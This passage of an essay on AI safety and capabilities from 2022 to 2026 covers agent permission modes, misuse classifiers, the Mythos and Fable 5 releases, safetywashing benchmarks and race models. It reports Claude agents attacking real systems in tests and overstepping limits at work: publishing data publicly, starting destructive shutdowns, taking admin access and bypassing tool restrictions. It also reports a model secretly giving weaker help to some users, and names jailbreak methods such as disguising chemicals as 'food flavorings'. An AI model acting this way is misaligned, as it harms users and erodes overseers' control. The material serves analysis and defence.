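At businesses that adopted auto mode, its users completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). More productive teams may have adopted it sooner, so the mode itself may have caused only part of the increase. Some increase is still plausible, because auto mode allows work that would be impractical if a person had to approve each command. At the technology company Nuro, for example, agents work on research overnight and return finished changes in the morning. The safeguard made the product more useful,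 which would be called a negative alignment tax if it were a training method. It also increased the amount of work that AI does without a person watching.

People wanted agents that worked without interruption, and for some months many of them got this by giving up human checks before a better replacement was ready. In June 2026, almost half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had set up a standing permission for shell commands, usually one broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. These figures are the best evidence from ordinary use that safety lagged.

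### Actions on real systems

In the summer of 2026, AI companies began to disclose that their agents had broken into real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported the first of Anthropic's cases on 30 July and noted a similar disclosure by OpenAI. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment of four incidents.

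The test conditions were very different from customer use. In each test, Anthropic had told a Claude model to break into a practice target and had assured it that it had no internet access. But a partner company had set up the tests incorrectly, so the models did have access. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its products. The models then attacked outside systems, in runs that took about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

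In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it concluded that the models were misaligned, because they dismissed strong evidence that the systems were real and kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm. When researchers replayed the most serious case with clearer signs that the target was real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. But Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned task. In one incident, the model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real.

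These failures seem to come from the same traits that make agents useful. A customer with a month of tedious work wants a model that keeps going for many hours and finds a way around obstacles. A model trained to do this also needs to recognise when an obstacle is there for a reason, which is harder to test than whether it finished the job.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, because customers don't normally tell Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is probably right about attacks, but milder versions of the same recklessness do occur in everyday work. Anthropic also found that the check in Claude Code's auto mode would have stopped two of the three incidents it studied in depth. Its description of auto mode includes three of the milder cases, which the check blocked inside the company. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report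 on a public website. In another session, it started a mass shutdown that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. When asked to set up read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full administrative control.

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more cases, from both the company's tests and its everyday work. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, run commands on a server by exploiting a flaw in the server's software, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier ones and said they had minimal impact. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that the company nevertheless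 cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

In testing, safety lagged behind ability. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe, partly because they had never included a security exercise with mixed signals about whether the target was real. Anthropic has since added one. In a simulation of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is still a rate few employers would accept from a person. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed or paused some training and releases, but that neither was stopping.

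There is less evidence about customers' sessions. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, for similar incidents and found no others as bad. Its study of auto mode examined real sessions from May and June 2026, but only ones its safety systems had already flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a company's live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because flagged sessions are unusual, the rate across all sessions must be much lower, but Anthropic did not publish it.

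## 2025 to 2026: safeguards become the condition of release

In 2022 OpenAI had to make GPT-3 more helpful before most people could get much out of it. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer a plainly useful model to the public, because an agent that can find and fix software flaws can also exploit them. For the most capable models, the main barrier to deployment had shifted from getting them to follow users' instructions to preventing misuse by a few dangerous users.

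### Rules written in advance

Developers had prepared for this with safety frameworks, in which a company commits itself to having certain safeguards before it releases a model with certain abilities. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. As the company described it in 2025, the policy requires a stricter standard of protection for any model that reaches a capability threshold, or that the company can't yet show to be well below one.

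In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first model Anthropic released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although the company had not established that the model needed it. Anthropic had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, which involved training them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and protecting their weights from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 protections must withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began work on these protections while its latest model still didn't require them, because it expected that its next models might, and so it could test the protections before depending on them.

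The new protections narrowly targeted help with the whole process of making such a weapon and did not try to hide single facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin. They also covered theft, since someone who steals the weights can run the model without safeguards. One measure limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The weights are so large that copying them at that speed would take long enough for Anthropic to notice.

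OpenAI made a similar decision about hacking in February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its own framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. By one measure the decision was late, because the scores of OpenAI's models on hacking exercises had already risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November, according to the company's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*. Exercises are easier than real targets, though, so the November model may still have been below the threshold.

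In both frameworks, the company that wants to sell the model also writes the rule, can revise the rule, and judges whether the model meets it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, criticised the company for changing an earlier commitment. One commenter wondered whether Anthropic had technically kept that commitment with Opus 4, because it had only treated the model as if it might have crossed the threshold. It is hard to tell whether this approach is cautious or a loophole, because a company that never determines whether a model has crossed a threshold may never trigger the duties that follow.

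### What a misuse classifier does

Users can often talk a model out of refusing. A misuse classifier is a separate program that reads the conversation and stops the reply if it looks dangerous, whatever the model itself was willing to write. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company built the kind it later used for Opus 4:

1. Researchers write a "constitution", a list of what users may and may not get. Recipes for mustard are fine, but recipes for mustard gas are not.
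2. Claude generates a large number of requests and replies of both kinds.
3. The researchers vary these, for example by translating them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. They train one classifier to judge requests and another to judge replies. They add harmless requests from a contractor so that the classifiers don't learn to block too much.

Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find one jailbreak that would make a Claude model guarded by the first prototype answer all ten forbidden questions, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical.

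An improved version reduced both the added computation and the added refusals. Of 10,000 automatically generated attacks, 86% succeeded against Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers required 23.7% more computation. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a version designed to block questions about chemical weapons. Within a week, one entrant had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a range of dangerous questions.

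Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the 2026 successor needs much less extra computing, about 1%, and refuses much less often, at a rate of 0.05%. It needs little computing because it seldom runs its larger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that a very small program called a probe screens every exchange, using numbers the model already computes as it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, which reads the request and the reply together. Attackers had got past the older version by, for example, having the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which looks innocent to a classifier that sees only the reply.

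The drop in false refusals is smaller than it looks. Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but Cunningham and colleagues report a production refusal rate of 0.073% for their own version of the older design. Measured from that rate, the drop is less than a third. The reduction in computing is more convincing, since the new system needs only 3.5% as much as the older design.

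Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the new system and found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the older system's rate, they would have found about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The new system is therefore probably stronger, but the much firmer result is that comparable protection now adds 1% to a company's computing bill, down from almost a quarter, so even a company under commercial pressure has little reason to skip it.

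### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had decided against general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time the company had published a model card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, without putting the model on sale. Anthropic gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies and other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that, in testing, Mythos needed 31 minutes to write a working attack on a publicly known flaw in the core of Windows.

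Anthropic tied wider release to safeguards from the start. In a passage that Willison quoted, it wrote that it first needed to "make progress in developing cybersecurity (and other) safeguards" that would block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test them on a less risky model. Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, accepted the restricted release because the risks seemed credible to him and defenders would gain time.

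On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone, under the name Claude Fable 5. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release". Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, told Nolan (2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*) that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails".

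Anthropic's behaviour fits this explanation, because for two months it had withheld a model that customers would have paid for. But it also had other reasons to release in June. It had filed for a stock market listing just over a week earlier, and Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, which may have been too expensive for most customers anyway.

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The same happens with apparent attempts at distillation (training a rival model on Claude's replies). At launch, this happened in less than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the safeguards against hacking, to Glasswing partners.

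Anthropic released the models before testers had run out of attacks to try. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic argued that perfect resistance was probably impossible. It aimed to make jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could catch them before anyone used them widely, so it began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days.

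Anthropic released Fable 5 before its biology safeguards were precise. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked so that people in other fields could use it. Building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

Anthropic also made one safeguard worse by rushing it. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 at first gave deliberately weaker help to people building advanced AI, without telling them. The policy analyst Dean Ball called this "shockingly hostile", and within days Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company explained that making a visible safeguard robust takes time because users can probe it, while a hidden one could be narrower and would let Anthropic "ship quickly with very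 few false positives". Anthropic called this the wrong trade-off and apologised.

### The government's order

Fable 5 was on sale for three days. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

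The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the method as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after two weeks of talks, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

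If those tests are right, the order did little for security, because anyone could have used another model. Officials and the company seem to have disagreed about what counted as a failure of the safeguards. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. In its view, the Amazon researchers had only got requests within that margin past the classifiers. An official who reads that somebody got past a safeguard may reasonably conclude that it is broken. At the time, the industry had no common scale for how serious a jailbreak is.

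Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the administration was already in conflict with Anthropic over military use of its models, and that some people saw the order as further punishment. Others thought the company had brought the order on itself by stressing how dangerous Mythos was. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote, "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand."

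The government let some US organisations regain access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic said that government researchers who tested both the old and the new safeguards agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

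A developer's own judgement had therefore not been enough to keep a model on the market. Anthropic had said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It now promised officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. It also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, OpenAI also had to show its GPT-5.6 models to the government before their wider release in July.

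Anthropic allows its next version, Fable 5.1, to search for software vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them, as *Made with Fable 5.1* explains. So most of what the Amazon researchers had obtained by a trick in June became an ordinary feature later that year.

### What false alarms cost

A safeguard that stops dangerous requests also stops some harmless ones, which are far more common. Suppose that 100 of every million sessions are dangerous and that the classifier catches them all. The table compares the 5% rate that Anthropic gave as an upper limit for Fable 5 with a hypothetical rate of 0.5%.

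| | Fallback in 5% of sessions | Fallback in 0.5% (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions affected, per million | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmless sessions affected | 49,900 | 4,900 |
| Harmless sessions affected per dangerous one caught | 499 | 49 |
| Chance that a user with 20 sessions has at least one fallback | 64% | 10% |

At 5%, most regular users will soon run into the safeguard, while at 0.5% most will not notice it for weeks. The last row assumes that fallbacks occur at random, but in practice they are concentrated in particular professions. A novelist may never see one, but a biologist saw them constantly in June and had little reason to pay twice the price of Opus 4.8 for a model that kept falling back to it.

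Users in these sessions still get an answer from a capable model, which is a large part of why Anthropic could use such broad classifiers. A 5% rate of outright refusals would have looked much worse. The 5% figure counts sessions, while the 0.05% figure for the 2026 classifiers counts single requests and covers a much narrower set of topics.

Commercial pressure showed in later changes to the safeguards. In August, Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mainly by rewriting the classifier's constitution to allow everyday questions about health and education. With Fable 5.1, it expected Claude Code users to see about 60% fewer interventions from the safeguards against hacking. Part of this reduction came from better precision and part from allowing users to search for vulnerabilities. A drop in interventions alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a safeguard has become more accurate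 or more lenient.

### Trusted users and open weights

Better classifiers can't fully solve this problem, because the same words can come from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code". In February 2026, the company started testing an approach that considers the user as well as the request. People who verify their identity get fewer refusals when they do security work.

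By April, OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It also added higher tiers, and customers in the highest could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. Anthropic also relaxed safeguards for vetted customers, and had already exempted some users from its ASL-3 classifiers in 2025. But it gave these customers the ordinary model with some safeguards removed, while OpenAI trained a separate, more permissive version.

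The two companies differed more over who should get access. In the same month that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted automated checks that could admit small organisations as well as large ones. It also judged its existing safeguards good enough to release its current models broadly. The companies were judging different models, so both may have been right. Wider access helps more defenders, but it also gives attackers more accounts to steal, and identity checks don't establish what users intend. Restricting access can delay defenders, as it did when Mythos 5.1 came out and only a set of US organisations could use it, while defenders elsewhere had to wait.

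Classifiers and identity checks will not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the person running the model can leave these safeguards out. In February 2026 OpenAI expected that many models with hacking skills, some with open weights, would soon be widely available. The developer of an open-weight model could instead filter material about cyberattacks out of its training data.

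Clever prompts can't undo filtering, because the model never acquired the filtered knowledge. But filtering weakens the model for defenders as much as for attackers, and someone with suitable data could train the missing skills back in. Developers also can't revise the filtering after release, because they can't update downloaded copies, as Meta had found with Llama. Anthropic, by contrast, could retrain Fable 5's classifier within three weeks of the government's order.

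### Earlier benefits and earlier exposure

Safeguards preceded the proven need for them most clearly with Claude Opus 4, whose protections were in place before anyone had shown they were necessary. Mythos became capable before its safeguards were ready, but Anthropic delayed the public release until they were. Fable 5 had strong safeguards from its first day, although their precision in biology lagged by about two months, and an agreed way to judge jailbreaks lagged further. All these safeguards were aimed at people who misuse a model, so they offered less protection against agents that do harm unasked, as some did in tests that year.

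The case that safeguards made beneficial use possible rests on the sessions in which they don't intervene. In more than 95% of sessions at launch, Fable 5 users got effectively the full ability of Mythos 5. Without fallbacks, Anthropic would have had to choose between offering that ability to everyone, including attackers, and offering it to a few dozen or a few hundred organisations. The biology classifier, for example, was crude and annoyed people, but it let programmers and analysts get the model weeks or months sooner.

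The same facts support the case that safeguards hastened exposure to risk. If confidence in the guardrails led Anthropic to release Fable 5 in June, it also allowed attackers to start looking for universal jailbreaks then. At least one government tester had already made progress toward one. Anthropic then loosened the safeguards under pressure from customers. It reported no critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1's safeguards in its tests, but it had also said that universal jailbreaks would probably be found eventually.

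These two cases differ mainly on what Anthropic would have done without adequate safeguards. If it would have released the model anyway, the safeguards reduced the danger without speeding up the release. If it would have waited, they brought forward both the benefits and the exposure to risk, and whether that was good depends on how much safer products add to or subtract from total risk. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview for two months, which is evidence that it would have waited for a time. This is weaker evidence that it would have waited a year, because it had a stock market listing ahead and OpenAI was already confident enough to release its own models broadly.

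## 2022 to 2026: how to weigh the capability effects of safety research

Christiano's rule for choosing projects was to favour work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general, which requires some way to measure both. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed that safety researchers measure how much a new method improves some aspect of safety and how much it improves scores that correlate with general capability, such as accuracy on a standard image benchmark. They called the second kind of improvement a capabilities externality. They did not think such improvements were bad in themselves, since a more intelligent system may avoid accidents but can also do more damage in the wrong hands. But many others already work on capabilities, so they thought safety researchers should aim to make AI safer than it would have become by default.

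Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, which means noticing that an input is unlike anything in the training data. They plotted image classifiers' accuracy against their ability to detect anomalies, and the two tended to rise together. A method that improves detection by making a classifier more accurate gets no credit, because ordinary progress would have had the same effect. Other methods improved detection with little change in accuracy, and they counted these as improving the balance between safety and capabilities.

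They were doubtful about RLHF by this standard, because its trainers reward models for summarising, answering questions and writing code the way users like, and users like smarter models. They suggested modelling more lasting human values instead, such as friendship and knowledge. They also advised people working on truthfulness to focus on honesty and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), because making a model more accurate is ordinary capabilities research.

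One objection is that some safety problems can be studied only in capable models, so safety researchers have to help build them. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied that many neglected problems don't need better models, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to build those models. Christiano's experience partly supports this, since most of the work that was supposed to follow RLHF went poorly on GPT-3.

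### Researchers who graded themselves

Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a questionnaire for researchers to attach to their papers, and filled it in for several existing ones. Their answers show how hard it is to separate progress in safety from progress in capabilities. One paper, on which both had worked, introduced 25 text adventure games that test whether an AI player behaves morally. To finish the experiments in reasonable time, the team had modified a software library so that GPT-2 generated text faster. Hendrycks and Mazeika listed this in the questionnaire as a small contribution to capabilities.

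Another example is adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to resist images altered to fool it. It scores very well on the balance of safety against capabilities because it makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary images and costs more to train. They acknowledged that, for the same reasons, most image classifiers in real use don't have it. A method can score well on this test because it has a high alignment tax, which also keeps developers from adopting it.

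Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) answered the questionnaire in *The Expertise Problem*, a project on RLHF itself. They simulated four teachers, each of whom judged some situations more reliably than others. Having the most expert teacher answer each query, instead of a randomly chosen teacher, raised the average final reward on a simulated walking task from 259 to 890. Real teachers' expertise isn't known in advance, so this mainly demonstrated the problem.

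In a questionnaire about how their work might hasten danger, the researchers answered that better reward models had already improved language models, might improve them further, and might let people with less expertise train AI for antisocial purposes. They also said RLHF could help AI keep up at tasks that are hard to specify, including alignment research. They expected a net benefit but were unsure, and thought the details of their project were unlikely to sway anyone with strong views about RLHF. Their answer was candid, but the questionnaire gave them no way to weigh the considerations it made them list.

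### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika then joined a larger project to measure the overlap. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether models that score well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones. Their method has three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them all on the same scale.
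2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. This gave each model a single capabilities score, which captured about 71% of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's correlation. For m models without ties it is

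ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [m(m² − 1)],

where dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. If four models keep the same order except that the top two swap places, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 80%. Identical rankings give 100% and opposite ones −100%. In the results below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
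|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understands long texts (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | gives good replies in conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
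| GCG | resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoids harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 67.5%. The benchmarks at the top of the table therefore correlate with capabilities about as strongly as capability benchmarks correlate with each other. Ren and colleagues found this for around half of the safety benchmarks they examined. They call presenting capability progress as safety progress "safetywashing", and a company can do it with these benchmarks just by training a larger model. More capable models did worse on the benchmarks at the bottom of the table, so a company can't improve those scores by scaling up.

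Small choices in a benchmark's design can determine which group it falls into. Ren and colleagues tested two measures of calibration on the same questions and found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error. For a well-calibrated model that is right with probability p, this term is p(1 − p). It is 0.24 for a model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and 0.09 for one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both models are perfectly calibrated, and the second gets a better Brier score only because it is more accurate.

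The correlations are imprecise. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 40%, the level below which Ren and colleagues called a correlation low, is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to nearly 70%. The correlations also describe differences between models, not the effect of a particular method on one model. A technique that made a given model more truthful without teaching it anything else would be real progress in safety, however strongly TruthfulQA scores correlate with capability across models. Ren and colleagues knew that researchers could hold the model fixed, but they expected people to stop doing so once a benchmark became popular. Their results are therefore good evidence about which benchmarks companies can abuse, but weaker evidence about which research is worthless.

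### Why RLHF can pass the test

If OpenAI had applied the test to RLHF, RLHF might well have passed, since it barely changed GPT-4's exam scores, and InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several academic tasks. A safety researcher who measured capability only by such scores would have seen better behaviour with little or no gain in capability.

Such tests usually make clear what kind of answer is expected, so they come closer to measuring latent capability. But the main spillover from RLHF was in usable and deployed capability.

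The high correlation for Chatbot Arena doesn't fill this gap. It shows that more capable models win more votes, but not how much human feedback adds to a given model. The questionnaire is more useful here because its list of general capabilities includes "executing clear instructions" and "helpfulness", so anyone filling it in honestly for InstructGPT would have to tick that box. But a tick doesn't show how large the improvement is, so a slight improvement would be recorded the same way as one that brings in 100 million users.

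A better test would give ordinary people the same model with and without the new method, let them try their own tasks, and then estimate how many more people would use the model with the method. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, where exposure is how much people come into contact with the danger. Wider use increases exposure, so the test's result would fit into their account of risk, but their balance between safety and capabilities leaves out wider use.

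### When a safer product causes more failures

The expected number of failures is the number of uses times the failure rate. Suppose a product is used 1 million times and fails once in every 1,000 uses, so about 1,000 failures are expected. If its developer cuts the failure rate to 1 in 10,000 and use grows to 100 million, expected failures rise to 10,000, even though each use is ten times less likely to fail.

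In general, failures increase when N₂p₂ > N₁p₁, which is the same as

N₂ / N₁ > p₁ / p₂.

Total failures rise only if use grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. If use responds steadily to safety, so that N is proportional to p^(−ε), then total failures are proportional to p^(1−ε). They rise as p falls if ε is greater than 1, which means a 1% cut in the failure rate raises use by more than 1%. In the example, ε is 2. It can't stay that high forever, because there are only so many people and tasks. When a product is near the limit of its market, every improvement in safety reduces total failures.

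This calculation attributes all the growth in use to safety work, which is usually wrong. If lower prices and better models would have brought 50 million uses anyway, the old failure rate would have produced 50,000 failures, and the improvement prevented 40,000 of them. The proper comparison is between the world with and without the safety work at the same date, but nobody has good estimates of what would have happened with chatbots without it.

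More failures may also be worth accepting. If each use brings a benefit b and each failure does harm h, the net benefit is

N(b − ph).

With a benefit of $1 per use, the example gives:

| Harm per failure | Net benefit before | Net benefit after |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $0.5 million | $95 million |
| $5,000 | −$4 million | $50 million |
| $20,000 | −$19 million | −$100 million |

The change does more good than harm if a failure causes less than $11,000 of harm, which is 11,000 times the benefit of one use. A wrong recipe or a clumsy email causes far less harm than that, but deleting a company's database may cause far more.

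The average failure rate can be a poor guide to the failures that matter most. Developers have good reason to reduce invented facts and rude replies because customers notice them, but the rate of very rare and severe failures may not change at all. Suppose one use in 10 billion helps someone cause a catastrophe, and this rate stays the same while common failures become ten times rarer. If the number of uses grows from 1 million to 100 million, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises from 0.01% to about 1%, even though the product seems safer to its users.

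This arithmetic works for accidents and misuse, where each use carries its own small risk. It works much less well for a model that seeks power for itself, because every copy would share the same flaw and a few copies in the wrong place might be enough to cause the harm. For that danger, whether the flaw exists matters more than how many people use the model.

### Races between developers

Safer technology can also change how much risk competitors are willing to take. The standard starting point is a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out. Each of n teams chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Less safety makes a team more likely to win. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e measures how much teams mind losing to one another.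 If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. Each team gains by cutting safety a little, which pushes the others to do the same.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, studied when safety research backfires in such a race. In their model, two states compete for a decisive advantage, and either can cause a disaster that harms both. The states' technical knowledge grows over time, partly by chance. In each period, a state can wait or deploy the technology. If it deploys, it chooses between safer versions and more powerful ones that are more likely to cause a disaster.

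In this model, safety research makes any given version less dangerous but makes the riskier versions more tempting. A simplified example shows how the second effect can outweigh the first. Suppose a state values deploying a weapon at 10 and a disaster at -100. It deploys only if the chance of disaster is below 10%. A more hostile state that values deployment at 30 accepts a chance of up to 30%.

| Chance of disaster if deployed | Actual risk, less hostile state | Actual risk, more hostile state |
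|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% (waits) | 20% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% |

Cutting the danger from 20% to 5% creates a risk from the less hostile state, because it had been waiting and now deploys. The more hostile state was going to deploy anyway, so the cut reduces the risk from it. Stafford and colleagues also find in their full model that safety research is more likely to help when hostility is high, even though hostility never makes a race safer. Past a certain point, further safety improvements reduce the risk in every case.

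The results of other models are also conditional. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. The firms can go on racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that the effect of cheaper computing on safety depends on whether extra computing improves safety or performance faster. Subsidising a developer that cares much more about safety than its rivals often helps, but subsidising one that cares only somewhat more can do harm.

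Some evidence suggests that people behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. Playing a game is very different from running an AI company, though. The models' results also follow from their assumptions, some of which fit AI companies badly. For example, several companies can sell chatbots profitably at once, so coming second is not the same as losing an arms race.

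By the same economic reasoning, capability research can improve safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers a reasonable developer who is in a hurry and has to trade usefulness against safety. If each further gain in usefulness matters less than the last, a more capable AI makes the developer more willing to give up some usefulness for safety. In Stafford's analysis, by contrast, states use a gain in safety to pursue more performance. Which account is more realistic depends on how much the developer cares about safety and how close its rivals are.

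### Safety that the market supplies

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, has made a broader case against much alignment research. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, would be dangerous because of the power it confers, whether or not people controlled it. It would speed up science, which might uncover cheap and simple ways to kill most of humanity.

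Companies need AI that customers, governments and the media will accept, so they pay for alignment research. Nielsen calls this market-supplied safety, and his main example is RLHF, which makes AI easier to sell and so brings superintelligence closer. But aligning one company's system doesn't stop armies or criminals from building systems without the same limits. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group, which spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. In this view, alignment researchers reduce some risks but hasten a larger one that their work doesn't address.

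Two months later Nielsen added a postscript answering objections to the essay. He accepted that any superintelligence would need to be aligned, but called alignment a subsidiary goal. A swimmer needs strong arms, he wrote, but one who trains only the arms will not reach the Olympics. He also admitted that he had no full alternative. He favoured work on governance, new institutions and slowing AI down, and he granted that institutions have coped with huge increases in destructive power before.

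The safety researcher Steve Byrnes objected to Nielsen that if a single superintelligence ends up dominating the world, nearly everything depends on whether it is aligned. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be the part that companies fund without encouragement. He thought the focus on alignment had probably both brought such a system closer and made it less likely ever to dominate, and he called the issue "genuinely very complicated".

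Nielsen's claim that companies would pay for alignment research anyway is also in tension with his belief that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similar more likely. If the claim is right, one more researcher hardly changes how much alignment research gets done, and so can't speed AI up by much. This shows that the researcher could do more good elsewhere, but it doesn't support the much stronger belief about extinction. That would require the researchers' work to have been hard to replace, as RLHF may have been in its early years.

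Nielsen's own account of markets, in *Which Future?* (2026), also leaves room for some alignment research. He explains that markets supply safety well when buyers soon feel the effects of a failure, as with air crashes, but badly when the harm comes decades later or falls on other people, as with asbestos and air pollution. Buyers can tell when a chatbot is rude, but not whether a model behaves well only during testing. By this reasoning, companies will underfund research on hidden behaviour, and safety researchers should do more of it. Nielsen believes that nearly all technical alignment work at the leading companies serves their business goals. This describes RLHF well, but is much less true of tests that might delay a profitable release.

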